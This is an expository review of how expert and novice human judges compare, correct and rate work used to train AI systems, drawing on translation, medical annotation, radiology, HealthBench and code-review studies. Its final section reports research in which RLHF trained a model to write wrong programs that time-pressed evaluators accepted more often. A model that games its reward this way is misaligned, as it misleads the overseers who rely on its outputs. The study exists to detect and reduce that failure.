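The annual WMT competition for translation systems provides far more judgements. For *Experts, Errors, and Context*, Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) collected new ratings of ten sets of translations in each of two language pairs, including human translations and the best machine ones. Crowd workers and professional translators rated each segment, usually a sentence, from 0 to 6. A separate group of professionals marked the errors they found, up to five per segment, and labelled each by type and severity. The penalty was usually 5 points for a major error and 1 for a minor one. These ratings and penalties produce a ranking, although they are not strictly comparisons because the judges scored each translation separately.

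| Judges | Places of the human translations, Chinese to English | Places of the human translations, English to German |
|---|---|---|
| The competition's own raters | 9th of 9 | 1st, 4th and 10th of 10 |
| Crowd workers, 0 to 6 | 2nd and 7th of 10 | 1st, 2nd and 5th of 10 |
| Professionals, 0 to 6 | 1st and 2nd of 10 | 1st, 2nd and 3rd of 10 |
| Professionals marking errors | 1st and 2nd of 10 | 1st, 2nd and 3rd of 10 |

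The competition's raters for Chinese were crowd workers, and they put the only human translation they rated in last place. This may be partly because they compared each translation with an English reference translation rather than the Chinese original, which can make a good translation look wrong if it uses different words from the reference. But when crowd workers rated on the same scale as the professionals, they still put five of the eight machines above one of the two human translations, and they gave their highest score to a machine. The competition's raters for German were researchers and translators, so its odd German ranking can't be due to crowd workers.

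The crowd workers rated everything generously. For German, their average scores ranged only from 4.85 to 5.31, while the professionals' ranged from 3.32 to 5.16. Each average covers well over a thousand segments, so most of the random error should have cancelled out, and the error that remains looks shared among the workers. Freitag and colleagues also found that some automatic measures of quality matched the professionals' error-based ranking better than the crowd workers did.

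The professionals' judgement is again the standard, so any taste they share would count as correct. This is less worrying than usual because two separate groups of professionals used different methods and both put every human translation first, and because the second group had to point to particular errors, which another translator can check. *Error Analysis Prompting Enables Human-Like Translation Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2023) reports that agreement between the professionals who marked errors was about 0.58 for German and 0.41 for Chinese, significantly better than with simpler ratings.

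Earlier researchers had good reason to trust crowd workers. Läubli and colleagues cite a 2009 study by Callison-Burch, which found that the pooled judgements of bilingual crowd workers were very similar to those of translation system developers. But those developers weren't professional translators, and the systems of that time were much worse, so their faults were easier to see. Crowd workers may still be able to rank a poor system below a good one, but ranking becomes harder when both translations are fluent, as it probably did with the best calculus scripts.

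### Where professionals had the largest lead

Professionals stood out more from novices when they corrected drafts or judged strong translations than when they translated from scratch, which is the opposite of what we would expect if comparing reduced the expert's lead. However, the novices also differed between tasks. Those who translated from scratch were trained students or junior professionals, while those who judged were mostly crowd workers and researchers. A crowd worker who can't rank two good translations would probably also translate badly, but none of these experiments tested this.

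None of these studies had the same novices and professionals translate, correct and compare. An 11-language project by Castilho and colleagues, described by Toral and colleagues, comes closest to testing judging and correcting together. Crowd workers rated machine translations higher than professionals did, and they also changed very little when they post-edited. The same failure to notice faults could explain both results. If so, novices asked to compare instead of correct would not have to fix faults, but they would still have to notice them, which is the part they find hardest. Stasimioti and Sosoni recommend that novices practise detecting errors, which might help with both comparing and correcting.

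## Medicine: labelling records, ranking images and revising health advice

Novice translators mostly failed by leaving errors uncorrected, and less skilled annotators of hospital notes do something similar. In *LLMs Accelerate Annotation for Medical Information Extraction*, Goel, Gueta and colleagues (2023) had seven people label the medicines in hospital discharge summaries. They highlighted every drug name, dose, route, frequency and duration, then linked the details that belonged together, so that "20 mg" went with the right drug. Each note contained about 84 of these details on average. Labelling a note from scratch is a demonstration, because a system can learn to produce the same labels, and fixing existing labels is a correction.

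All seven people had a medical background, from medical assistant to attending physician, and long experience of similar work. They started with notes from a pilot set of 16, and the three who did best became the experts. This is expertise in the strict sense because it was judged by performance on the task, so a medical assistant could qualify ahead of a physician.

Goel and colleagues compared the labels with an existing answer key. Recall is the share of the details in the key that the annotator found. Precision is the share of the annotator's labels that are correct. F1 combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), so it is high only when both are high. The experts had an F1 of 0.900 and took 16.2 minutes per note, while the non-experts had 0.792 and took 18.7 minutes.

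The difference came entirely from recall. Labels from both groups were equally trustworthy, with a precision of 0.89, but the experts' recall was 0.91 and the non-experts' was 0.71. In a note with 100 details, an expert would find 91 and add 11 false labels, while a non-expert would find 71, miss 29 and add 9 false labels.

A second non-expert could fill most of these gaps if the omissions were random. Two people who each miss 29% of the details independently would both miss only about 8%, so together they would find as many as an expert. They would need 37 minutes and might add twice as many false labels. But if non-experts tend to overlook the same details, perhaps because they don't recognise certain abbreviations, a second one would add little. Only one person labelled each blank note, so we can't tell from the experiment whether the omissions were random.

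Non-experts were also less precise at linking the details to the right drug. When a label counted as correct only if the annotator had linked it to that drug, experts had a precision of 0.86 and an F1 of 0.87, while non-experts had a precision of 0.79 and an F1 of 0.71.

### How long an expert needs to repair the labels

A different expert then corrected each person's labels. An expert also corrected the labels that PaLM 2, a Google language model from 2023, gave the same notes. Goel and colleagues report the total time for labelling and correcting, so the expert's correction time is that total minus the labelling time.

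| Who labelled the note first | F1 before correction | Minutes to label | Expert's minutes to correct | F1 after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert (93 notes) | 0.900 | 16.2 | 6.1 | 0.911 |
| Model (same 93 notes) | 0.802 | — | 12.0 | 0.899 |
| Non-expert (123 other notes) | 0.792 | 18.7 | 11.7 | 0.909 |
| Model (same 123 notes) | 0.805 | — | 10.8 | 0.912 |

Experts and non-experts labelled different notes, which could have made one group look better. But the model scored almost the same on both sets, so the two sets were probably about equally hard.

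Correcting a non-expert's labels took nearly twice as long as correcting an expert's. Most of the extra time probably went on adding labels the first annotator had missed. Correctors added about 16 missing labels per note when a non-expert had gone first, and about one when an expert had. Goel and colleagues estimate that adding a label takes 0.29 minutes, so adding 15 more would account for 4.3 of the 5.7 extra minutes.

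The expert saved only 4.4 minutes by starting from a non-expert's labels instead of labelling the note alone. The non-expert spent 18.7 minutes on those labels, so the arrangement is cheaper only if a non-expert earns less than about a quarter of an expert's wage. The final labels were slightly more accurate, at 0.909 compared with 0.900, but starting from the model's labels gave the same accuracy and saved the expert as much time without a non-expert.

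Unlike the non-experts, the model labelled too much. Goel and colleagues had tuned it that way because they expected experts to delete false labels faster than they could add missing ones. They estimated that a deletion takes almost no time, but the margin of error is almost half a minute, so a deletion could take as long as an addition. The correction times also raise some doubt that deletions are faster. The model missed about 12 fewer details per note than the non-experts, which should have saved the expert about 3.4 minutes, but it saved only 0.9 minutes. Checking and repairing the model's false labels probably took up the rest.

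The experts brought all four sets of labels to nearly the same standard, but they left slightly more false labels when they started from the model's labels than from a person's. Precision was 1.4 percentage points lower, a statistically significant difference. The corrected labels had an F1 of only about 0.5 for the duration of a treatment, compared with 0.9 for drug names. At least some of these errors may be disagreements about definitions. For instance, the model labelled oxygen as a medication, which Goel and colleagues thought was a reasonable mistake.

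None of the non-experts corrected existing labels. Someone who misses 29% of the details when labelling a note from scratch might do much better with a draft that already contains most of them, or might simply accept the draft's errors. Studies of doctors who receive wrong suggestions can help show which is more likely.

### Doctors who follow a wrong suggestion

People who see an answer before forming their own tend to stay close to it, which psychologists call anchoring. When the answer comes from a machine, medical researchers usually call it automation bias.

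*Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow* describes the nearest test of correction, an experiment by Gertz and colleagues. The researchers planted errors in radiology reports, such as omissions and left-right confusions. Senior radiologists found 89.3% of them, while a group of residents (doctors in specialist training) and attending radiologists found 80.0%. The less senior group missed nearly twice as many errors, even though its members presumably knew there were errors to look for, which a doctor checking a real draft does not.

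*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (Atman, Uludag and colleagues, 2026) tested residents who had no such warning. Twenty radiology residents read written descriptions of 15 invented breast-imaging cases. Each description came with an estimate of cancer risk, supposedly from an AI system, and a short interpretation. The residents then chose between a biopsy, more imaging, a short-term follow-up and ordinary annual screening. Each case had one version with a sensible estimate and another with a badly wrong one, and each resident saw only one version. The ten advanced residents were in their fourth or fifth year and had completed a rotation in breast imaging. The other ten were in their first three years.

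*Augmentation or erosion?* reports an earlier experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read real mammograms and assigned each to a standard category of suspicion. The system's first ten suggestions were all correct, which was meant to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Readers | Correct decisions after a good suggestion | Correct decisions after a wrong suggestion |
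|---|---|---|
| Early-stage residents (Atman) | 77.3% | 45.3% |
| Advanced residents (Atman) | 90.7% | 89.3% |
| Inexperienced radiologists (Dratsch) | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced radiologists (Dratsch) | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced radiologists (Dratsch) | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups in Dratsch's study were almost equally accurate when the suggestion was right, but differed by up to 26 percentage points when it was wrong. A good draft can therefore hide a lack of skill, as happened when novice translators worked from machine translations that already contained the right terms. A designer who tests novices only on good drafts might wrongly conclude that they correct as well as experts.

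The two experiments differ in how far experience protected people. Atman's advanced residents hardly followed the wrong estimates, while Dratsch's most experienced radiologists lost 37 points. The wrong estimates in Atman's experiment may have been easier to reject, since they differed from the sensible ones by 33 to 80 percentage points and the system had no record of being right. The residents also read descriptions of the findings, so they didn't have to find anything in an image. Dratsch's radiologists had to decide whether to trust their own reading of the image or a system that had just been right ten times in a row.

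Neither set of figures includes readers who worked without suggestions, so part of the early-stage residents' fall from 77.3% to 45.3% may come from losing good advice rather than from receiving bad advice. The review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated study of 223 health professionals which suggests that bad advice does cause harm, because wrong recommendations reduced their accuracy significantly below what they achieved unaided. The review also reports that juniors and non-specialists more often agree with a machine when it is wrong.

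Atman's early-stage residents were less confident in the estimate when it was wrong, with a median rating of 3 out of 5 compared with 4 when it was sensible, but many still acted on the wrong estimate. Among the advanced residents, median confidence fell from 5 to 1. Asking novices to flag drafts they doubt may therefore catch some errors that they would fail to correct, which also seemed possible for novice translators.

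Showing doctors a model's reasoning doesn't reliably help them. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, doctors made a diagnosis, saw a language model's answer, tried again, and then saw the model's reasoning before a third attempt. When the model's answer was biased, their second diagnosis was often no better than the first or even worse, and seeing the reasoning did not change this. But a doctor who rightly keeps a correct diagnosis after bad advice also counts as "no better", so this result doesn't necessarily mean the advice did harm. The estimate is also extremely imprecise, with an odds ratio that could be anywhere from 6 to nearly 6,000.

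In all these studies except the one with planted errors, people made decisions and did not edit text. If novices edit in the same way, their corrections would be worst in drafts with serious errors, where a system most needs correction.

### Agreeing about which eye is worse

An annotator who compares two images has no single suggested answer to follow. Comparison can also help when experts disagree on a diagnosis, as happens with retinopathy of prematurity, an eye disease of premature babies. Doctors look for "plus disease", in which the retina's blood vessels are abnormally wide and twisted. They call milder changes "pre-plus".

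In *Plus Disease in Retinopathy of Prematurity*, Kalpathy-Cramer, Campbell and colleagues (2016) asked six experts to classify 34 retinal images as plus, pre-plus or normal. Each expert had at least ten years of clinical experience with the disease and five publications about it. Their agreement was poor, with an average weighted kappa of 0.27 and only 0.06 for one pair. The experts also compared the images in pairs. The researchers turned these choices into rankings with the Elo method, which rates chess players from their wins and losses. The experts' rankings had an average correlation of 0.84.

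The experts could judge severity similarly and still use different cutoffs for diagnosis. Suppose two doctors rank ten images in the same order from mildest to worst, but one diagnoses plus disease in the worst three and the other in the worst six. They disagree about only three images, yet their kappa is just 0.44. Comparing images doesn't require a cutoff, so it removes this source of disagreement.

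Part of the improvement from 0.27 to 0.84 comes from the change of statistic, because differences in experts' thresholds lower kappa but not the correlation between their rankings. When Kalpathy-Cramer and colleagues averaged the experts' classifications, the resulting severity ranking correlated at 0.92 with the ranking from comparisons. A designer with several experts' diagnoses could therefore recover most of the ranking without asking for any comparisons.

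The severity at which doctors diagnose a disease also changes over time. *Plus disease in retinopathy of prematurity*, a study of diagnostic trends, compared two cohorts of experts about ten years apart. The cohorts' rankings of severity correlated at 0.94, but the later experts diagnosed plus and pre-plus disease at milder stages. A system trained on the earlier diagnoses would have learned an outdated threshold, while one trained on comparisons would still be right about which eye is worse.

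Comparisons also brought experts and non-experts into closer agreement. Kalpathy-Cramer and colleagues collected comparisons on a larger set of 100 images from experts and five other graders, three of them physicians. Across everyone's rankings, the average correlation was 0.97. This is the closest match between experts and non-experts in any of the comparison studies so far, and far closer than the 0.64 for novices who judged calculus scripts.

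The task suits non-experts because they can see that one set of vessels is more twisted than another without knowing the cause. The graders were also working on a retinopathy project, so they had probably seen many such images. As with the calculus scripts, a high correlation over a wide range of severity doesn't show that people can order two borderline images, which are the ones a doctor would most want help with.

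A ranking is also not enough to treat a baby, because somebody still has to decide how bad an eye must be before it needs treatment. A reward model can be trained without that decision, using only judgements of which of two outputs is better. With training, people who aren't doctors can learn to make the decision. *Development and validation of an artificial intelligence based screening tool* describes an Indian screening programme that trains and accredits technicians to read retinal images. Their agreement with specialists on whether a baby needed treatment had a kappa of 0.63 at the lowest technician level and 0.85 at the highest. Those technicians are close to being experts on this task, although their credentials would class them as novices.

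Another solution is to give the experts more categories. According to *Does field of view matter?*, the 2021 international classification already describes the changes as lying on a continuum. The experts in that study split plus disease into three grades. In *SmartPlus*, four experts independently sorted 76 images into five levels, then met to settle their differences. This gives each image a single label, but the label reflects where one group agreed to draw the line.

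### Radiologists who both compared and corrected

Tanno, Barrett and colleagues (2023), in *Consensus, dissensus and synergy between clinicians and specialist foundation models*, asked the same group of experts both to compare reports and to correct them. They trained a model, Flamingo-CXR, to write reports on chest X-rays, then recruited 16 certified radiologists in India to judge its reports on 554 cases from intensive care in the United States and hospitals in India. In the comparison task, a radiologist saw an X-ray, the model's report and another radiologist's original report, without knowing which report was which, and chose the better one or called them equally good. In the correction task, the radiologist saw one report, selected any passage that seemed wrong, and wrote a replacement. Two radiologists judged each case.

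The table gives the average number of errors that radiologists found per report, with the clinically significant ones in brackets.

| Cases | Model's reports | Original reports |
|---|---|---|
| United States, abnormal X-rays | 0.41 (0.29) | 0.13 (0.10) |
| India, abnormal X-rays | 0.12 (0.09) | 0.15 (0.11) |
| India, normal X-rays | 0.04 (0.01) | 0.09 (0.08) |

Experts disagreed with each other fairly often. For abnormal X-rays, the expert judges found at least one error in more than 10% of the original reports from each country. Some of these may not have been errors, because the original radiologists could see the patient's history and earlier scans, while the judges saw only one image and could not check a sentence about changes since the last X-ray.

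The comparison task may have exposed faults that the correction task missed. On the abnormal American cases, both radiologists preferred the original report 38% of the time, but Tanno and colleagues report that only about 20% of the model's reports contained a clinically significant error. One of the model's typical faults was omitting a mild finding, such as a little fluid around the lung. Radiologists could notice such an omission by comparing the two reports, though some of their preferences may just reflect a more detailed style.

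Tanno and colleagues then took the reports that needed changes, put in the radiologists' replacements, and asked different radiologists to compare the results with the originals. Before correction, at least one of the two judges rated the model's report as good as or better than the original in 63% of the Indian cases and 54% of the American ones. After correction, the figures were 80% and 66%.

These percentages are less impressive than they seem. If each judge independently accepted the model's report half the time, at least one would accept it in 75% of cases. Even after a certified radiologist had corrected the model's report, both judges still preferred the original in a third of the American cases.

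Some of the corrections were poorly written. One radiologist replaced a sentence with the word "Cardiomegaly", which means an enlarged heart. Tanno and colleagues note that such edits made a report more accurate but unnatural to read. A system that imitated the corrected reports would learn that style along with the medicine. A lack of expertise can't explain the poor writing, because all the correctors were specialists. They may have written so briefly because they were asked to fix errors rather than produce a finished report.

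The study had no novices, so it doesn't show whether experts' advantage over them is larger in comparing or correcting. But it shows that a draft corrected by an expert isn't necessarily the better of two reports.

### When physicians grade health advice

In 2025, OpenAI published HealthBench, a test of how well language models answer health questions. It contains 5,000 conversations, each with a rubric, which is a written list of criteria for a good answer. Test designers also use rubrics in law and finance. *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) explains that each criterion adds or subtracts points. An answer about chest pain might gain points for advising the person to call an ambulance and lose some for giving a wrong dose. *ClinConsensus* (2026) reports that the work involved 262 physicians and 48,562 criteria, with a median of 11 per conversation.

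Writing a rubric isn't quite demonstrating, comparing or correcting, because the physician states in advance what a good answer would contain. Another person or a language model can then apply those criteria to any number of answers. HealthBench uses GPT-4.1 for this.

Physicians can still disagree about whether an answer meets a criterion. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, report that agreement between physicians in the original study ranged from 55% to 75%, about the same as between physicians and the grading model. They also analysed 60,896 judgements by 186 of the physicians on whether an answer met a given criterion. In 22.5% of cases, physicians judging the same answer disagreed.

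Physicians who judged the same answer gave the same verdict about 78% of the time. However, they said that the criterion was met in 77% of all judgements, and two physicians who said "met" at random at that rate would agree about 65% of the time. The observed agreement was therefore a little over a third of the way from chance to perfect agreement. The original range of 55% to 75% is lower, probably because it comes from a measure that gives "met" and "not met" equal weight.

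Differences in how strict or lenient physicians are explain very little of this, as differences between physicians account for only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts. Differences between criteria account for 15.8%. Borgohain and Mariathas interpret the remaining 81.8% as noise in how physicians respond to particular cases. That is too pessimistic, because the remainder also includes real differences between answers. For example, some answers tell the patient to call an ambulance and others don't, and physicians can often agree on which do.

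More specialised graders might not help much. Physicians who judged answers in their own specialty disagreed with colleagues about as often as those who judged outside it. However, Borgohain and Mariathas had to guess each physician's specialty from the cases that person had graded, which they acknowledge could hide a real effect.

Clearer, more complete conversations might do more to reduce disagreement. The odds of disagreement were about two and a half times as high when a conversation lacked important information or used an ambiguous phrase, but they didn't change when the medicine itself was uncertain. Adding a missing age or test result costs less than hiring another specialist, though missing information and ambiguity, too, explain only about 3% of the variation.

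Physicians mostly agreed about clearly good and clearly bad answers, and split on those in between. This is partly a result of how Borgohain and Mariathas measured quality. They used the same verdicts, so an answer could get a middling score only if physicians disagreed about it. A smaller effect remained when they left out the case in question. Other experts also have difficulty with borderline cases. In a study of breast biopsies that Borgohain and Mariathas cite, pathologists' diagnoses matched the reference 75.3% of the time overall but only 48% of the time for borderline abnormal cells.

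Even if physicians agreed on the criteria, the criteria could be wrong. *GAPS* (2025) criticises HealthBench because physicians wrote and weighted its criteria without giving a reason for each weight or linking it to medical evidence. *GAPS* instead generates its criteria from clinical guidelines. This would expose a mistaken belief that physicians share, unless the guidelines contain the same mistake.

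The way a test combines points also affects what counts as a good answer. In HealthBench, an answer can make up for a missed criterion by meeting others. ClinConsensus, a Chinese test with 30 criteria per case, gives no credit to an answer that meets too few of them. Two tests based on the same physicians' opinions could therefore rank the same answers differently.

### Physicians' own answers and their edits

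Experts can also write the answers themselves. For *HealthBench Professional*, Hicks, Trofimov and colleagues (2026) collected physicians' answers to 525 tasks that clinicians bring to ChatGPT, such as a question about a patient's treatment or a request to draft a document. A physician in the relevant specialty answered each one, with unlimited time and web access. Three or more physicians wrote and revised each task's rubric. The scores run from 0 to 100 and are adjusted for length, so that an answer doesn't win just by being longer (*InclusionMed*, 2026).

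The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reports that the physicians scored 43.7. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 48.1 on its own and 59.0 inside ChatGPT for Clinicians. By this test, a system that imitated the physicians' answers would have been learning from worse answers than a model could already produce.

The physicians who wrote the answers were presumably as capable as those who wrote the rubrics, yet the answers earned fewer than half the points. This fits the premise that recognising good work is easier than producing it, even for experts. But the comparison is uneven, because one physician wrote each answer while at least three worked on each rubric over several rounds. A colleague might also accept a short answer that leaves out what every specialist knows, though it would lose points under a rubric.

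OpenAI built the test and used it on its own models, as The Decoder points out. Hicks and colleagues made it harder for those models by including about 3.5 times as many difficult examples as in the original pool. In about a third of the tasks, physicians had deliberately tried to make a model fail. This should have favoured the physicians. But the rubrics were developed from conversations with ChatGPT for Clinicians, so their writers may have come to expect the kind of answer it gives.

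Physicians can compare answers faster than they can write long ones. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026), 149 practising American physicians compared answers from four AI systems to questions in their own specialties. The median comparison took 127 seconds, which is enough time to read two answers and notice a familiar mistake, but probably not to look up the evidence for an unfamiliar claim. The questions came from users of OpenEvidence, one of the four systems, which may have favoured that system.

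When a model is already better than the doctor at a task, the doctor has to recognise which parts of its answer to keep. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 randomised trial that suggests this is difficult. Fifty physicians worked through written cases, some with a language model and some with only their usual resources. The median score for diagnostic reasoning was 76% with the model and 74% without it, which was not a significant difference. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it, so the physicians who had it could have done better by copying its answers.

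Early-stage residents accepted too much of a machine's output, while these physicians apparently accepted too little. Telling doctors to be more sceptical would help the residents but harm the physicians. Both groups needed to be better at recognising when the machine was wrong.

Doctors now correct machine drafts in ordinary practice, editing software-written replies to patients' messages before sending them. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found 35 studies of such drafts. Judges often rated the drafts at least as highly as doctors' own replies. In real clinics, however, doctors used few of the drafts and edited nearly all those they used, and the time savings were inconsistent.

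In *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians' Electronic Communication*, a doctor replaced a 103-word draft about a patient's elbow pain with a 59-word reply. The draft had suggested discussing an X-ray or physical therapy at the next appointment. In another reply, the doctor kept the draft's first paragraph and added details about the patient. A model can learn from the first edit that doctors prefer shorter messages, but it can't learn to supply the details in the second unless it also has access to the records or memories the doctor took them from.

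These doctors are experts who know the patient and are responsible for the reply, so they have a stake in the result that a hired annotator lacks. But if they discard the worst drafts and write their own replies, a system that learns only from edited drafts will get no corrections for its most serious failures. To learn from those failures, it would also have to include the discarded drafts and treat each reply that a doctor wrote instead as a demonstration.

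## Programming: writing, judging and repairing code

Most of the medical studies checked a doctor's judgement only against another doctor's. Programs are easier to check, because anyone can run one and see whether the output is right. Programming teachers also routinely test the same students on reading and writing code, so their exams give some evidence on whether people can judge work they could not produce.

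### Reading code before writing it

Tracing a program means working out by hand, line by line, what it will do with a given input. *Relationships between reading, tracing and writing skills in introductory programming* (Lopez, Whalley and colleagues, 2008) analysed the exam papers of 38 students who had just finished a first course in Java programming.

| What the students had to do | Average mark |
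|---|---|
| Put the jumbled lines of a short program in order | 83% |
| Trace code without a loop | 77% |
| Trace code with a loop | 48% |
| Explain in plain English what code is for | 40% |
| Write code | 37% |
| Explain why a faulty program sometimes stops | 25% |

The students did much better at ordering or tracing simple code than at writing their own. But they scored lowest on finding the fault in a program that usually works, which is the task most like reviewing code. These percentages also depend on how hard the examiners made each question and how they marked it. *Let's Ask AI About Their Programs* (2024) points out that a wrong program can earn some marks for resembling a right one, while a traced answer may only be marked right or wrong.

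Lopez and colleagues found that students who were good at reading code also tended to be good at writing it. Marks for writing correlated at 0.63 with marks for tracing loops and at 0.56 with marks for explaining code. The correlation with tracing loop-free code was 0.30, not significant by the strict standard they used. They first subtracted the part of each mark predicted by performance on an essay question, so general ability probably doesn't explain the whole link.

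A correlation doesn't show which skill comes first. *Further Evidence of a Relationship between Explaining, Tracing and Writing Skills*, by Lister, Fidge and Teague, gives more direct evidence from 146 students learning Python, all of whom had already done well on some simpler questions. The students traced three short programs and wrote one that finds the items occurring exactly twice in a list.

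| Programs traced correctly | Students | Share who wrote a good program |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 86 | 65% |
| 2 | 38 | 53% |
| 1 | 18 | 11% |
| 0 | 4 | 0% |

About 30 students traced everything correctly but could not write a good program. Of the 22 who traced at most one program correctly, only two could write a good one, and one of those two had also explained code poorly. Five other students explained code well despite tracing it badly, though Lister and colleagues suspect that some of them made lucky guesses. They think most students need some minimal ability to trace and explain code before they can write it systematically. After that, they think the skills develop together, so students need not master one before starting the next.

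Later work supports a link between tracing, explaining and writing code more than it supports a fixed order for learning them. *Mining Hierarchies with Conviction* (2024) found that tracing was a prerequisite for writing, explaining and ordering code. But Fowler, Smith and colleagues (2022) repeated the Java study with more than 600 students in *Reevaluating the relationship between explaining, tracing, and writing skills in CS1*, and the original hierarchy was not among the models that fitted best, although similar ones were. They also concluded that marks from a single moment cannot show in what order people should learn the skills. They describe an experiment by Kumar, which is more informative because it changed what students practised. After a session of tracing problems, the students wrote significantly better code than before, mainly because they made fewer syntax errors. Some of that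 improvement may have come from taking a second test.

These results give some support to using novices as judges. About a fifth of the Python students could read a program but not yet write one. If many people are at this stage, a designer could hire them to compare programs. Correcting programs may take more skill than comparing them. Fowler and colleagues describe studies by Yamamoto in which the ability to modify a program depended on the ability to explain code, though those studies had too few students to test such complex models properly.

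### Why reviewing is harder than tracing

One loop in the Java exam shows how much easier tracing is than reviewing. The loop started with a result of 0, went through a list of numbers, and replaced the result with any larger number it reached. The students had to give the output for [1, 2, 3, 4, 5], which is 5, and for [20, −10, 6, −2, 0], which is 20. They earned 32% of the marks.

Suppose a programmer wrote this loop to find the largest number in any list. It would be faulty, because it gives 0 for the list −3, −1. A student could trace both of the exam's lists correctly without noticing the fault, because the loop gives the right answer for both. A reviewer has to know what the program is for and think of an input that breaks it.

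Longer programs are even harder to check, because a program with ten independent yes-or-no decisions has 1,024 possible routes and a trace follows only one. A reviewer therefore has to understand what the parts do together. Lister and colleagues cite earlier research in which academics asked to explain a piece of code almost always summarised its purpose, while some students correctly described each line without saying what the whole was for. Someone who reads code only line by line can check individual steps but can't tell whether together they do what the user wanted.

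### Paid reviewers and planted bugs

Even people with years of experience miss faults in short programs. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) studied contractors who helped to train OpenAI's ChatGPT. The contractors reported a median of five years' experience with Python, so they count as experts by years of work rather than by a test.

To create an answer key, the researchers paid contractors to plant subtle bugs in programs that ChatGPT had written. In one example, a user wanted a function that makes a given number of empty lists. ChatGPT's version created a new list each time. The contractor changed it to create one list and repeat it, so the output looks the same, but adding an item to one list adds it to all of them. Contractors then described each bug as if they had caught it in a review. They were also supposed to test the bug on a machine critic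 three times and plant a trickier one if the critic caught it every time, though the researchers did not strictly enforce this rule.

Other contractors then reviewed the programs, spending a median of about 50 minutes on each. They could run the code and consult manuals. Two language models, ChatGPT and CriticGPT, reviewed the same programs without running them. OpenAI had trained CriticGPT on contractors' ratings of critiques. Both models caught substantially more of the planted bugs than the contractors did, even though the contractors who planted the bugs had looked for ones that a machine might miss. Contractors who compared the reviews without knowing their source preferred CriticGPT's to the human ones more than 80% of the time.

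McAleese and colleagues give three main reasons for the contractors' poor results. Most importantly, the contractors made fewer comments when they worked without a model's help. They also sometimes lacked knowledge of the subject, such as how a particular Python library works, and some of the bugs were simply hard to find. The first reason suggests that better pay or instructions might have helped. The second is a lack of expertise in the particular task, despite five years of Python experience. The contractors could decline any program, but they declined only 4%, mostly because the task was broken or not in English. They probably often didn't realise that they lacked the knowledge.

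McAleese and colleagues think that some people could surely beat the models, and the study doesn't rule this out. It had no separate group of novices or specialists. Planted bugs also differ from the mistakes that models naturally make. On a set of natural bugs, contractors preferred CriticGPT's reviews to human ones 63% of the time. This test was more favorable to people because it included only bugs that a person had already noticed.

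In another condition, each contractor edited CriticGPT's review. This is a correction task in which the draft is a critique instead of a program. The contractors often deleted comments or left them unchanged, but seldom added any. The edited reviews were more complete than those that people wrote alone. They contained fewer false claims than CriticGPT's own reviews, but were no more complete. People who correct programs might also remove errors but add little that is missing, which would fit the tendency of doctors to stay close to a machine's suggestion.

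McAleese and colleagues also tried true comparisons. They gave contractors pairs of solutions to hard competition problems, one that passed all the tests and one that failed, and 20 minutes to pick the one that passed without running any code. Contractors became much less accurate as the problems got harder, and critiques from an early model did not help significantly. The researchers had needed many attempts to get a correct solution from the model, so both programs in a pair were presumably plausible. As with fluent translations, seeing two attempts side by side was not enough to identify the better one when the difference was hard to see.

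### What a false alarm costs

A reviewer who lists more problems will catch more bugs but will also report more that don't exist. CriticGPT reported more nonexistent problems than human reviewers did, though fewer than ChatGPT. In one case, it reviewed a function meant to open only files inside a particular folder. It found a real security flaw, but it also flagged the function for opening files only for reading, although the user had not asked for it to do anything else with them.

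False alarms are expensive because somebody has to investigate them. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, which describes a later automated reviewer at OpenAI, express the value of a comment as:

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose that a real bug would take an hour to fix later, that checking a reviewer's comment takes 5 minutes, and that a false alarm wastes another 10. If half of the comments are correct, each one saves the programmer 20 minutes on average. If only a fifth are correct, each one wastes a minute on average, so the programmer would do better to ignore the reviewer.

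How many false alarms are acceptable depends on who receives the comments. Trębacz and colleagues accept more of them when the reviews are used to train a model, because no programmer has to read them. For programmers, they made the reviewer more selective. False alarms could still harm training by teaching a model to avoid harmless code. McAleese and colleagues could not say how many would be too many, because finding out would have required a separate training run for each level of false alarms.

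Machine critiques can also reveal mistakes in data that people have already checked. McAleese and colleagues ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training answers that one contractor had rated flawless, most of which were not about code. When CriticGPT reported a problem, a contractor who rechecked the answer with access to the critique confirmed a substantial problem 24% of the time. Contractors who rechecked answers rated flawless without critiques gave similarly poor ratings 6% of the time. The difference doesn't show exactly how much people had missed, because the 24% figure covers only answers that CriticGPT had criticised and the critique may have influenced the contractor.

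Trębacz and colleagues found that being able to run code and search the whole project helped the newer reviewer catch more serious problems and raise fewer false alarms. At OpenAI, programmers changed their code in response to about 53% of the reviewer's comments. This figure measures usefulness rather than accuracy, because a programmer may ignore a correct but trivial comment or act on a mistaken one.

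Trębacz and colleagues also found that reviewing code can take much less computation than writing it. The reviewer found a large share of the serious problems in a test set with a small fraction of the computation the writing model had used. But the set contained only problems that an earlier automated reviewer had found and people had confirmed, so it could not show how many faults both reviewers had missed. Those faults matter most if reviewers share blind spots.

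### Programs that learn to look right

Training can make shared blind spots worse. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) studies this in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to earn people's approval. After the researchers trained a model with an imperfect measure of success, human evaluators working under a time limit accepted more of its wrong programs than before.

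To find out whether the imperfect measure was responsible, the researchers retrained the model, rewarding it only when a program passed every available test. More of the programs were correct, and the rate at which evaluators accepted wrong ones rose much less. The evaluators also became more confident, and their confidence matched their accuracy better. This suggests that the model became so misleading mostly because it was rewarded for programs that only seemed to work, rather than because it practiced programming.

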